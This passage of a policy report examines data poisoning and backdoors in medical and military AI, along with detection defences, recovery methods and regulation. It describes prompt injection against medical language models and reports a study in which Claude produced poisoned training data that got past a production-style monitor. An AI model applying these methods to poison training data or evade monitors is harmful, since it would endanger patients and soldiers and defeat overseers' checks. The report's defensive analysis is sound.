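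The trial tested hidden instructions rather than poisoned data, and no patient's treatment depended on it. To have the same effect, poisoning would have to teach a model to argue persuasively for bad treatment, which is harder than teaching it one false fact. Still, the result shows that a doctor's signature does not prove the doctor made an independent check.

Training may not stop a faulty AI from misleading doctors. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its answers. Doctors who could consult a sound AI averaged 84.9% on a diagnostic reasoning score, while those whose AI gave planted errors in three of the six cases averaged 73.3%. In one of those three cases, the AI supported its wrong diagnosis with an electrical muscle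 test that was not in the patient's file. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70% of participants consulted the AI, so the effect on those who did was probably larger than the difference in averages. Because every doctor took the course, the trial cannot show whether it helped.

Explanations from the software don't reliably help either. In an earlier American study that Bihorac describes, 457 clinicians became 11.3 percentage points less accurate when they saw biased predictions. Showing them which parts of the X-ray the model had used made little difference.

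Review is least effective when reviewers never see the model's mistakes. Suppose doctors in the hypothetical unit examine only the soldiers the model flags. With the poisoned model, they would examine 70 soldiers, find all 70 unfit, and conclude that the model was excellent, while the 30 unfit soldiers it missed would be on the deployment list.

Human review also fails when the reviewer looks at the same false data. Semafor reports that people reviewing the Minab site with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that it was a military target. A doctor who checks a fitness assessment against a falsified record would likewise have little reason to doubt the assessment. Examining the soldier would provide a check that doesn't depend on the record.

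People rely on an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. This is a particular problem for supply forecasts and battle plans, which nobody can check against a photograph.

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, and Feldstein calls the time available for review "exceedingly small". Reviewing 1,000 targets for 30 minutes each would take 500 hours, which about 21 people could complete in a day if they worked without a break. A large military could find 21 people, so the shortage of time is partly a choice. But Michigan Public (2026) reports that the Pentagon had sharply cut back the office that worked to prevent accidental strikes on civilians.

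Doctors may have a legal reason not to disagree with AI. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports research finding that doctors who overrule AI could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. If that is right, hospitals are asking doctors to act as a safeguard against AI errors, but courts may hold them liable for doing so.

### Second sources

Checking a second source of information is often a better safeguard than rechecking the first. In the hypothetical unit, the simplest second source is the soldier. A medic who asked would catch many of the 30 mistakes, because someone with a torn knee ligament knows about it whatever the record shows. The mistakes are therefore less worrying for injuries than for conditions with no symptoms, such as an irregular heartbeat that appeared only on a test. Some soldiers, though, would hide an injury because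 they want to deploy with their unit.

Duplicate databases give less protection because two systems that copy the same entry provide only one piece of evidence. If the entry is false, both will be wrong. Separate systems can also fail if nobody compares them. At Minab, for example, the correct information was in an American intelligence tool for more than six years before the strike.

### Are there easier attacks?

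Ransomware, which encrypts an organisation's files and demands payment to unlock them, is a proven threat to hospitals. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 National Health Service trusts. No comparable case of poisoned medical AI is public, so a hospital with a limited budget should probably worry about ransomware first.

However, ransomware and poisoning affect readiness differently. Small Wars Journal notes that ransomware "announces itself", while a poisoned model may run for months or years. A commander whose medical records are locked knows that the unit's status is uncertain and can delay the deployment or have people examined by hand. A commander using the poisoned fitness model receives a report that 93% of the unit is ready, and deploys it. Ransomware is therefore better suited to stopping a force immediately, while poisoning better suits an attacker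 who wants the force to deploy in worse condition than its leaders believe.

Malicious instructions are a more direct alternative to poisoning. A language model may treat text in a document as an order, so an attacker can hide an instruction in a web page or file that the model will retrieve. *Medical LLMs Exposed to Prompt Injection Risks* calls this a documented weakness and warns that it could produce unsafe treatment recommendations. The attacker doesn't have to influence the model's training, wait for a new version or rely on a planted fault surviving. An attacker can test the instruction the same day if they have access to a similar model.

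The critics are probably right that malicious instructions are a more pressing threat to language-model assistants than poisoned training data. In the trial by Barrit and colleagues, instructions alone were enough to make an ordinary model dangerous. The risk grows as hospitals let such systems do more. Patil and colleagues distinguish software that drafts text for a clinician's approval from software that can place orders or message patients by itself. The second kind could carry out a hidden instruction before anyone read it.

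The argument is weaker for other kinds of AI. A model that predicts pump failures from vibration readings or finds tumours in scans doesn't process instructions, so an attacker has to use another method, such as poisoning or evasion. Even for language models, the choice between hiding instructions and adding false data is partly artificial, since anyone who can hide an instruction in a patient's file can also add a false allergy. The false allergy may be harder to catch because it looks like any other entry, while a filter can look for text that resembles a command.

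## How can poisoning be detected and contained?

Defenders can stop some false data before training, limit the effect of what gets through, and return to an older model if they find a fault. Each defence has known gaps, so a hospital or armed force needs several. The table lists the defences in the order they apply to the data.

| Defence | Catches | Misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures and provenance | Changes made after someone signed the data | False data that an authorised person signed | Record-keeping at every step |
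| Screening | Examples that look odd or resemble known poison | Poison that looks ordinary | Good data lost; staff time |
| Partition voting | Small numbers of false examples of any kind | Larger numbers; faults in a shared pretrained model | Accuracy, especially on rare cases |
| Robust averaging | Extreme updates from a minority of partners | Small, steady changes | Less influence for partners with unusual patients |
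| Model inspection | Many simple backdoors | Weak or complex backdoors | Computing power; false alarms |
| Monitoring in use | Suspicious inputs; disagreement between models | Faults that all the models share | Extra models; staff time |
| Recovery | Faults that someone has already found | Records and models derived from the bad one | Storage, retraining and practice |

### Signed data

An intruder who can replace a file may also be able to replace its published fingerprint. A digital signature makes this harder. The signer combines the fingerprint with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the file and whether it has since changed. A hospital could have each scanner sign its images and each radiologist sign the diagnosis, then set its training program to reject anything unsigned.

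Signing records would stop an intruder who can write to the archive but has no key. It would not stop a technician who signs a false record, and a military camera would also sign a picture of a dummy tank. Signing an old archive today does not show whether anyone tampered with it earlier.

A provenance record also records which scanner made an image, who labelled it and which models trained on it. Much of its value comes after an attack. In the hypothetical unit of 1,000 soldiers, tracing the fault to one clinic cut the checking from 500 clinician-hours to 75. But every legitimate change, such as resizing an image or removing a patient's name, alters the fingerprint, so someone has to record and sign each one.

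### Screening for odd examples

To find false examples, some screening programs look for examples that differ statistically from the rest, and others look for labels that disagree with those of similar examples. People are poor at spotting pictures that an attacker has changed slightly but left correctly labeled. In an experiment that Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) cite in *SAGE*, 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of such pictures.

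SAGE starts with a few pictures that an expert has examined closely. In the main tests there were 22: two confirmed poisons and two clean pictures from each of ten classes. The program compares every other training picture with these and estimates the probability that it is poisoned:

P(poisoned) = Σⱼ wⱼgⱼ / Σⱼ wⱼ

Here gⱼ is 1 if verified picture j is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, and the weight wⱼ grows with its similarity to the picture under test. SAGE discards the picture under test if the result is 50% or more. A network trained on a separate collection measures the similarity, so the poison cannot influence that measurement.

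The team tested SAGE on CIFAR-10, a public collection of 50,000 small photographs, with 500 of them poisoned to make a model misclassify one chosen picture. Across nine versions of this test, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 on average and discarded 1.5–2.0% of the collection. The attacks then succeeded in at most 5% of trials, compared with 15–100% without a defence. In one version, a rival method also reduced the attack's success rate to 5%, but it discarded about 40% of the pictures. SAGE lowered the model's accuracy by up to 5.1 percentage points.

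Backdoors were harder to stop. Four backdoor attacks that had worked on 90–94% of marked pictures still worked on 13–46% after SAGE cleaned the data. On a collection with 200 classes, SAGE found only about half the poisons, but this still reduced a targeted attack's success rate from 30% to 10%.

SAGE needs two confirmed poisons to start, so it is better at finding the rest of a known attack than at discovering a new one. Han and colleagues did not test SAGE against an attacker who designs poison to defeat it, and they warn that it may perform worse on medical images.

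False alarms would also be a bigger problem in a real archive. Between a third and a half of the pictures that SAGE discarded from CIFAR-10 were clean, even though 1% of the collection was poisoned. Suppose a hospital has a million scans, 250 of them poisoned, and SAGE again finds 97% of the poison and wrongly discards 0.7% of the clean scans:

Poisoned scans discarded: 0.97 × 250 ≈ 243

Clean scans discarded: 0.007 × 999,750 ≈ 6,998

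Only about one discarded scan in 30 would be poisoned. The hospital could spare 7,000 scans of common conditions, but losing its few scans of a rare tumour would cause some of the harm the attacker intended. It would be safer for a radiologist to check the flagged scans of rare conditions before anyone deletes them.

Text needs different methods. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes a program that predicts, before training, how a dataset will change a language model's behaviour. The team used the predictions to filter UltraChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that had already passed OpenAI's filter for fine-tuning data. In multiple-choice tests of four models, bad behaviour was least common after this filtering, although an ordinary filter did equally well on one model. Nobody had deliberately poisoned the data, but the result shows that a commercial filter can miss examples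 that make a model worse.

A determined attacker can get poisoned data past screening. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) told Anthropic's language model Claude to write training data that would pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production, but make a small research model behave badly. Claude succeeded after enough attempts. The test deliberately favoured the attacker by letting it practise against the monitor. Nobody deployed the resulting models, and screening is only one of Anthropic's defences.

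The number of attempts matters a great deal. If each batch of harmful data had an independent 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 200 batches would pass is:

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87, or 87%

An attacker who learned from each rejection would do even better. Buyers can reduce this risk by not telling suppliers exactly why a batch failed and by investigating any supplier whose batches fail repeatedly.

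### Training on separate partitions

Another approach limits the effect of each false example that gets through. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, divide the training data into separate parts, train one model on each, and combine the models' predictions by vote. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part based only on its content, so adding false examples cannot change which parts the genuine ones go to.

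Suppose 70 of 100 models class a vehicle as a tank and 30 class it as a truck. Each added or deleted example reaches only one model, so it can change at most one vote. After 19 such changes, the worst possible result is:

Tank: 70 − 19 = 51 votes

Truck: 30 + 19 = 49 votes

Suppose each model is trained on a separate part of the data, and 70 models vote "tank" while 30 vote for another label. The answer is guaranteed to stay "tank" if an attacker adds or deletes fewer than 20 examples, however cleverly designed, because each change affects only one model. A twentieth change could produce a tie. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because the new version may land in a different part and affect a second model, so the guarantee covers fewer than ten altered examples. It does not ensure that the answer is correct, since the 70 models may have been wrong to begin with.

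Training each model on only a fraction of the data lowers accuracy. The last column of the table gives the number of training examples that could be added or deleted with at least half of the test pictures still classified correctly.

| Training data | Models | Accuracy | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 |
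| German road signs | 50 | 89.20% | 20 |
| German road signs | 100 | 55.90% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |

In the SAGE experiments, an ordinary network trained on all of CIFAR-10 was about 95% accurate. It was a different type of network from the models trained on split data, so splitting the data may not explain the whole gap of 25 percentage points. Using more models can even reduce the protection. With 250 models, each was trained on only about 200 photographs, and their votes were so divided that changing a few could change the result.

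The defence loses much less accuracy if the attacker can change only labels. Levine and Feizi trained every model on all the pictures without labels, then gave each model the labels for only its own part of the data. With 50 models, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 90.89%, and at least half of the test pictures would still be classified correctly if 25 training labels were false. This version would suit a hospital that trusts its scanners but not the annotators it hires.

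Partition voting is weakest on rare cases, where a few false examples do the most damage. If an archive has ten scans of a rare tumour and the hospital splits it among 50 models, at least 40 of them will be trained without a scan of that tumour and will probably outvote the rest. The guarantees also cover few poisoned examples compared with known attacks. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 added documents, and a developer would need at least 500 models, all giving the same answer, to guarantee protection against that many. And if all the models start from the same poisoned pretrained model, they may all have its fault.

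Better voting rules may not help much. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that partition voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence if its unproved conjecture is true and each model learns as efficiently as possible. If so, the main way to improve the defence would be to use models that learn more from fewer examples.

Training several models on separate parts of the data doesn't have to take longer than training one model on all of it. In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) trained 16 smaller networks on separate parts of a collection of 1.28 million pictures in a total of 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for one full-size network. Predictions took about two to eight times as long, depending mainly on the number of models. This delay is probably acceptable for a scan that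 a doctor will read the next day, but less so for a drone that has to avoid an obstacle.

### Robust averaging in federated learning

In the earlier example of federated learning, nine hospitals proposed raising a parameter by 1, and a tenth nearly cancelled them out by proposing to lower it by 8. Robust averaging uses a calculation that extreme values cannot dominate:

Ordinary average: (9 × 1 − 8) / 10 = 0.1

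Average with each change capped at 1 in either direction: (9 × 1 − 1) / 10 = 0.8

Average without the highest and lowest values: (8 × 1) / 8 = 1

Median: 1

Taking the median of each parameter works as long as most partners are honest. But honest hospitals never agree exactly, so a dishonest one can stay within their normal range and still pull the model in the wrong direction over many rounds.

Robust averaging can also discard an honest partner's update. If the tenth hospital treats children, lowering the parameter by 8 may be right for its patients, but taking the median still discards that change. The partners could reduce this problem by grouping similar hospitals, or by letting each one fine-tune the shared model on its own patients' data.

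These calculations also conflict with the privacy measures that hide individual updates from the server. Cryptographers have designed ways to calculate a robust average of hidden updates, but these methods need more computing and communication than simply adding the updates together.

### What TrojAI found

A buyer who never sees the training data can only examine the finished model. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, started the TrojAI programme in 2020 to find out how well this works. Research teams submitted detection programs, and government testers ran them on hidden sets of clean and backdoored models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives the results.

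The teams settled on two methods, weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for unusual statistical patterns in a model's parameters. It is fast but works less well on large models, where a backdoor changes only a tiny part of the model. Trigger inversion searches for a small change to the input that reliably forces the model to give a certain answer. It needs far more computing but was arguably more successful, especially as the models grew.

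The testers scored each program by the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The best trigger-inversion programs scored 0.86 to 0.93 on image classifiers, 0.93 to 0.96 on object detectors, and 0.92 to 0.95 on older language tasks such as answering questions about a text. They scored 1.00 on one set of large language models, but only 0.71 on models that classify network traffic.

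Those scores probably overstate how well the programs would do elsewhere. Teams tuned their programs to each round of the competition, and several programs did poorly on models from other rounds. The perfect score on language models was for detecting backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. When testers ran the top four programs on a set that included 12 models with weaker backdoors, the worst result was close to guessing. But in a round on question answering, weaker backdoors typically lowered the score by less than 0.05. Even a weak backdoor could be useful to an attacker who gets many chances to use it.

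Clean models also caused false alarms. If a model's training images show cows mainly on grass, it may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and a detector can mistake this shortcut for a planted trigger. Such an alarm may still be useful, because an attacker could exploit the shortcut too. But most models in a real library are presumably clean, so most alarms there would probably be false.

Reese and colleagues call large language models "a security crisis" because the number of possible text triggers makes the usual search impractical. The programme did little or no work on models with more than seven billion parameters, so its results provide little evidence about today's commercial assistants. Inspection looks more promising for a hospital's image classifier or a drone's object detector, though even there trigger inversion would miss targeted poisoning that has no trigger.

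### Monitoring, and the untested MEDLEY proposal

Defenders have another chance to stop a backdoor when its trigger appears in an input. One TrojAI team built a program that compares a model's internal response to each new picture with its responses to 300 clean ones, and corrects the response if it looks wrong. With the program in place, backdoored classifiers of road signs gave the attacker's answer for only 7% of pictures with the trigger and the right answer for 96% of ordinary pictures. In a related test, the attack's success rate rose from 18% to 29% when the reference pictures came from a different subject. The team also had to train the program on 288 classifiers, half of them with known backdoors, and few hospitals could assemble a similar set.

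Defenders can also check a model's answers against recorded facts, as Alber and colleagues did with their knowledge graph, or against other models. Abtahi proposes the second method, called MEDLEY (Medical Ensemble Diagnostic system with Leveraged Diversity). A radiology department, for example, would run the current version of its model alongside earlier versions and other vendors' products. Radiologists would review the cases on which the models disagreed and look for patterns in particular groups of patients. Defenders don't need to know the trigger to use MEDLEY, and it could expose targeted poisoning as well as backdoors.

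Its usefulness depends on how staff count the disagreements. Suppose two models each give the wrong yes-or-no diagnosis to 10% of patients, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on:

2 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.18, or 18% of patients

In 1,000 patients, that is 180 disagreements. Suppose an attacker poisons one model against a group that makes up 0.5% of patients, and its error rate in that group rises to 60%. The models will disagree on 58% of the group, but the group has only five patients in every 1,000, so the total rises from 180 to 182, which nobody would notice. After 10,000 patients, the group would have produced about 29 disagreements instead of nine, and someone counting disagreements by group would probably notice.

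Real models' errors are correlated. Different products often do poorly on the same difficult scans, and vendors may have trained them on the same public data or built them on the same foundation model. If the models share a fault, they will give the same wrong answer. An older version of a model helps only if it predates the attack.

Abtahi describes all eight MEDLEY configurations as unvalidated theoretical proposals and has not assessed how much computing they need or whether they are clinically feasible. The idea is sensible, and a hospital that already has two suitable products could try it at modest cost. But managers should not count MEDLEY as a working safeguard until someone plants faults and measures how often the comparison detects them.

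### Why a fault is harder to remove than a file

Deleting a false record from the training data does not change a model that has already learned from it. During training, each batch of examples slightly shifts many parameters, and the next batch shifts them again from their new values, so no single parameter holds the false record. To remove its effect exactly, engineers would have to know how the rest of the training would have gone without it. A simple dosing formula is an exception, because a computer can recalculate it from the corrected records almost immediately.

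Engineers can try to repair a large model without retraining it from scratch, by fine-tuning it on clean data or removing the neurons that respond to a suspected trigger. A TrojAI method called Selective Amnesia first trains the model on clean examples with random labels to erase both its proper task and the backdoor. It then retrains the model on its task with a small set of correctly labeled examples.

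TrojAI scored such repairs on two results at once:

Fidelity = (share of attack success removed) × (share of accuracy kept)

For example, a repair that cuts a backdoor's success rate from 90% to 9% and the model's accuracy from 95% to 90% scores 0.90 × 0.95, or about 0.85. The score includes retained accuracy because engineers could remove any backdoor by destroying the model.

Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is still unsolved. The Anti-BAD Challenge (2026), a competition to remove backdoors, used a similar combined score, and the winning team averaged 90.98% across six tasks, with 76.21% on its worst. The score is the geometric mean of usefulness and backdoor mitigation, so a model that kept all its usefulness could score 76.21% with a mitigation score of only 58%. Outside a competition, engineers who don't know the trigger cannot measure how much of the backdoor is left.

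Retraining from scratch is more dependable, but only if investigators find enough of the false data. Suppose an attacker plants 500 documents of the kind that Souly and colleagues used. If investigators find half, the remaining 250 could still create the backdoor, but if they find 400, the remaining 100 would probably be too few. A partial clean-up can work, although investigators rarely know how many documents they have missed.

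Partition voting reduces the amount of retraining needed after poisoning. Fifteen false records can affect at most 15 of 100 models, so engineers could retrain those and keep the other 85 if the provenance record shows which partitions contain the false records.

The fault may also have spread beyond the model. After a hospital replaces a poisoned AI note-taker, the tool's errors remain in patient records that doctors have signed, and the next model may train on them. Other teams may have fine-tuned copies of the poisoned model. A full recovery has to trace both the errors and the copies.

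### Going back to a clean version

The fastest repair is to restore a version of the model from before the attack, if one exists. Abtahi estimates that many attacks on medical AI would take 6 to 12 months to discover. A hospital that kept only the last three monthly versions would then have no clean version to restore, so hospitals need to keep some versions for several years. If the original pretrained model was poisoned, every version may be affected, and the hospital will need a different starting point.

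A backup should include the finished model and the training data, labels, training program and pretrained model used to make it. At least one copy should be stored where staff with everyday access cannot change it. Repeatable training also helps, because an investigator could repeat the training and check whether the stored model came from the stored data. Levine and Feizi sorted their data and fixed the random choices in training so that the same data would always produce the same model. Exact repetition is harder for very large models, which train on many processors at once.

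An old version of the model may be free of poison but less accurate because of drift, so staff should test it on recent cases with trusted diagnoses before they rely on it.

While engineers do this work, doctors and soldiers need to manage without the AI. Suppose a radiology department reads 200 scans a day with AI and 140 without it. If a replacement takes ten working days, the backlog will be:

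(200 − 140) × 10 = 600 scans

A practice day would show the department whether 140 is realistic and help it decide which patients can wait. Military units need the same practice. A headquarters that has cut its fire-support staff to 20 because of AI should find out in an exercise how many targets those 20 people can handle by hand.

Having radiologists practise reading scans without the AI can also help to detect poisoning. If they read a random sample of scans before seeing the model's answers, the model's mistakes cannot influence their judgement. The hospital can then compare the two sets of readings and investigate any group of patients for whom the model does unusually badly.

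## What do regulators and defence ministries require?

None of the main American and European rules explicitly requires a hospital, manufacturer or armed force to test an AI system for poisoning before using it. Several mention poisoning, but most of these are advisory, and the clearest binding one will not apply to medical devices until 2028. The rules already in force mainly concern insecure software, altered records and injured patients, so they cover poisoning only when it involves one of these.

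### Medical devices in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether manufacturers may sell most medical devices in the United States. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act applies to anyone who asks the FDA to authorise a "cyber device", meaning one that contains software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The manufacturer must plan how to find and fix vulnerabilities after sale, issue patches, list the device's software components and give reasonable assurance that the device is secure. The FDA's current guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), applies the definition broadly enough to include a device that connects only through a USB port during servicing.

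Section 524B does not mention poisoning or training data. The manufacturer of a scan reader has to list the device's software libraries, but not the hospitals that supplied the training scans. The duty to issue patches also fits poisoning awkwardly, because the FDA describes a patch as something that "modifies device code", whereas repairing a poisoned model usually means changing its parameters. The general duty to keep the device secure probably covers tampering with training data, but the section does not specify how.

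The FDA's draft guidance on AI devices, published in January 2025, is more specific. It names data poisoning as a threat to diagnosis and suggests authenticating data, looking for anomalies and comparing digital fingerprints. It also asks for security tests, including fuzz testing, which feeds the device malformed input to see whether it fails, and penetration testing, in which experts try to break in. Neither test is likely to find a backdoor, because a poisoned model can run smoothly on a secure network.

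Following the draft's advice on ordinary performance testing might catch more poisoning than following its advice on security. The FDA wants manufacturers to keep test data away from developers and generally to collect it at different sites from the training data, so that false labels in one hospital's archive would not also be in the test data. It also asks for separate results by sex, age, race, disease, site and type of scanner. These groups don't usually have to be large enough for statistical significance, but even 20 patients in a group would expose a fault as large as the one in the earlier example of a poisoned diagnostic model. The FDA asks manufacturers that start from a pretrained model to state where they got it and which data set its developer used.

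The draft is not binding, and the final version will also be a recommendation. In October 2026 the FDA made finishing it a top priority for the next 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Even a draft can influence manufacturers, since they need the agency's permission to sell. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* describes a "dramatic increase" in the agency's security questions about AI devices, including questions about poisoning. This is the law firm's impression from its clients' cases, without numbers.

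Rules for generative AI are at an earlier stage. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper to seek input on how it should assess and monitor medical devices that use generative AI. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, as Hall Render notes in *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026).

Medical device manufacturers are legally required to report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions. If poisoning caused an AI scan reader to miss cancers, this duty would apply only after someone had connected the missed cancers to the device. The FDA recommends monitoring a device's performance after sale, which could reveal the connection sooner. However, it generally doesn't require a monitoring plan from manufacturers that use the 510(k) route, which is for devices similar to ones already on sale.

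Software that schedules operations or drafts clinical notes usually doesn't count as a medical device, so the device rules don't cover some of the systems through which false data could spread furthest.

### Europe's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act has the clearest binding rule. Its Article 15 applies to "high-risk" AI, which includes many medical devices. The article, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires developers to take measures "where appropriate" to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on training data (data poisoning) and on pretrained components (model poisoning). The European Commission's *Article 15* page adds that these measures should suit the system's risks and context. Article 10 also requires developers to manage the origin, labelling and quality of their data.

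These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them because the technical standards for proving compliance were not ready. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives the new dates. Stand-alone high-risk systems, including software for emergency patient triage, must comply from 2 December 2027. AI in medical devices has until 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. A device model already lawfully on sale by then is exempt from the duties unless its design materially changes, so hospitals could be buying exempt devices for years afterwards.

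Article 15 doesn't prescribe a test for poisoning or a required level of resistance. Nolte and colleagues, in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, found shortcomings in its wording and hope to influence the standards that will put it into practice. The article defines poisoning as manipulation of training data, so a false allergy that an AI assistant reads in a patient's record falls outside the definition. The article also requires systems to resist "unauthorised third parties" who try to alter their outputs, but this doesn't cover a hospital employee with permission to edit the record.

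The Act also exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exemption would cover a triage model built only for an army's field hospitals, but not a commercial model sold to both armies and civilian hospitals.

### Do privacy laws prevent detection?

Abtahi argues that the laws protecting patients' privacy, mainly the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), also protect poisoners. The argument is strongest for Abtahi's scenario in which organised fake patients tell false histories to AI note-takers. Each visit looks legitimate and the bills are accurate, so the hospital can discover the plot only by comparing many patients' records. It may feel unable to do so without evidence of a plot.

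HIPAA forbids hospitals to use or disclose identifiable records without the patient's permission, with some exceptions. One covers "health care operations", which include auditing and fraud detection, so a hospital can search its own records for suspicious patterns. But it can normally send identifiable records to another hospital for fraud detection only if both have had that person as a patient. HIPAA does not restrict properly anonymised records, but these make it difficult to tell whether the same person visited several hospitals.

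The GDPR bans the use of health data unless an exception applies. Abtahi writes that it requires explicit consent for automated pattern analysis that significantly affects people, but also that it permits processing for legitimate security interests. The two statements are easier to reconcile if one separates analysis from decisions, because the GDPR's restriction on automated processing concerns decisions made solely by a machine. A program that cancelled the appointments of patients it flagged as suspicious could violate that restriction, while one that gave an investigator a list of records to check normally would not.

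Abtahi calls these "operational hurdles rather than insurmountable legal barriers", and says most institutions avoid large-scale searches of identifiable records because they fear breaking the rules. This is Abtahi's own reading of the law, but it seems right. The laws restrict searches across several hospitals, but within one hospital the obstacle is mostly caution. That caution is understandable, since a privacy violation can bring a fine and a search for poisoning may well find nothing.

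The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus, lets organisations that use high-risk AI systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where strictly necessary to find and correct bias. Previously, only the systems' developers could do this. Poisoning aimed at one ethnic group would look like bias, so a hospital could investigate it without first proving sabotage.

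Both privacy laws also require hospitals to guard against tampering. HIPAA's Security Rule makes them protect electronic records from improper alteration. Under the GDPR, unlawful alteration of personal data is a breach, and the organisation must normally tell the regulator within 72 hours of discovering it unless harm to people is unlikely. Neither law mentions poisoning, but the GDPR's rule may be the strongest reporting duty now in force for poisoned patient records.

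### The Pentagon's duties and waivers

Section 1513 of the US National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Department of Defense to write a security framework for the AI it buys. The framework must cover supply-chain risks, including data poisoning. Section 1512 requires a department-wide policy on AI security, including protection against tampering with models. Contractors have to follow the framework only when the department puts it into procurement rules or contracts.

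Contract rules already require many defence contractors to report cyber incidents within 72 hours. These contractors would have to report an intruder who altered training data on their networks. But a contractor that downloaded a public data set and later found it was poisoned might not have to report anything, because nobody had attacked its network.

Meanwhile, the department has been removing obstacles to AI. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes the department's January 2026 strategy, which calls for it to adopt leading commercial models within 30 days of their release. The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive testing requirements unless they come from an Act of Congress. The board therefore cannot waive sections 1512 and 1513, but it can waive the department's own rules on how thoroughly to test a model.

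Kane and Chaudhry support faster adoption, but argue that the Pentagon can't evaluate what it adopts. Its independent testing office lost about half its staff in 2025 and has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. Congress authorised a testing sandbox, a team to evaluate AI and a body to assign responsibility for oversight, but by August 2026 the deadlines for all three had passed and none existed. A presidential memorandum in June called for AI to be reliable and controllable, but assigned no office to check this and provided no money for checks.

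The article doesn't discuss poisoning, but the weaknesses it describes would make poisoning harder to detect. In 2024 the Maven targeting system identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and the article reports finding no newer public figures. Without regular measurements, nobody can tell whether a model has become worse, let alone why. The Pentagon also often lacks the contractual right to train AI on data from its own operations, which makes doubtful outside data harder to replace.

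Better funding might not be enough. Kane and Chaudhry want independent centres to test each new model for accuracy, invented answers and malicious instructions. Those tests would be valuable but would miss a backdoor unless a tester happened to use its trigger.

The Pentagon's 2024 test of medical chatbots had a similar limit, because it did not test for poisoning. Participants looked for faults in the finished chatbots' answers and recorded more than 800 possible vulnerabilities and biases. The published account mentions no planted data, search for triggers or check of where the training data came from. Some of the findings could in theory have come from poisoned data, but the exercise could not distinguish them from ordinary errors. Fox's *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets* reports that the department planned to turn the findings into reusable test sets.

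### Britain and NATO

The British Ministry of Defence's directive *JSP 936* (2024) requires its staff to assess and manage the risks of AI throughout a system's life. The British government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) mentions data poisoning, but it is voluntary and covers AI in general.

NATO's 2021 AI strategy says that allies must "strive to protect" AI from interference, manipulation and sabotage. The 2024 revision includes plans for closer cooperation on testing. Both are political commitments, so each country decides how to test its own systems.

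### Advice on data, and the House report

The most detailed official advice on poisoning is the data-security guidance that the NSA and its partners published in May 2025. It recommends signed data, provenance records and repeated testing. Its intended readers include defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure, but they have to follow it only if a contract or another rule requires it.

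The National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI 100-2, a taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, is also voluntary. It gives regulators a common vocabulary and describes the limits of known defences. It does not set a standard that a model must meet, so a manufacturer cannot cite it as proof that a model has not been poisoned.

In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees proposed a different approach, based on where a model comes from. Their report, which The Record covered in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), concerns Chinese models that anyone can download and run. The chairs call American companies' growing use of these models a security risk and warn that removing them later would take years. They recommend barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and developing American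 alternatives. These recommendations to the government create no new duty.

A ban would make it harder for a Chinese developer to deliver a deliberately backdoored model to an American contractor. It would not protect against false data on the public web, which American developers also collect. Enforcement would also require tracing where models came from, because a company can fine-tune a Chinese model and sell it under another name.

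### The remaining gaps

| Rule | Binding? | Names poisoning? | Requires a test for it? | Requires incident reports? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 524B | Yes | No | No | No, but other device rules cover deaths, injuries and malfunctions |
| FDA draft on AI devices | No | Yes | No | Only repeats existing duties |
| HIPAA | Yes | No | No | Yes, for privacy breaches |
| GDPR | Yes | No | No | Yes, for most harmful alterations of personal data |
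| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes | No specific test | Yes, for serious incidents; medical devices mostly follow existing device rules |
| US defence act, section 1513 | On the department | Yes | Left to the framework | Left to the framework |
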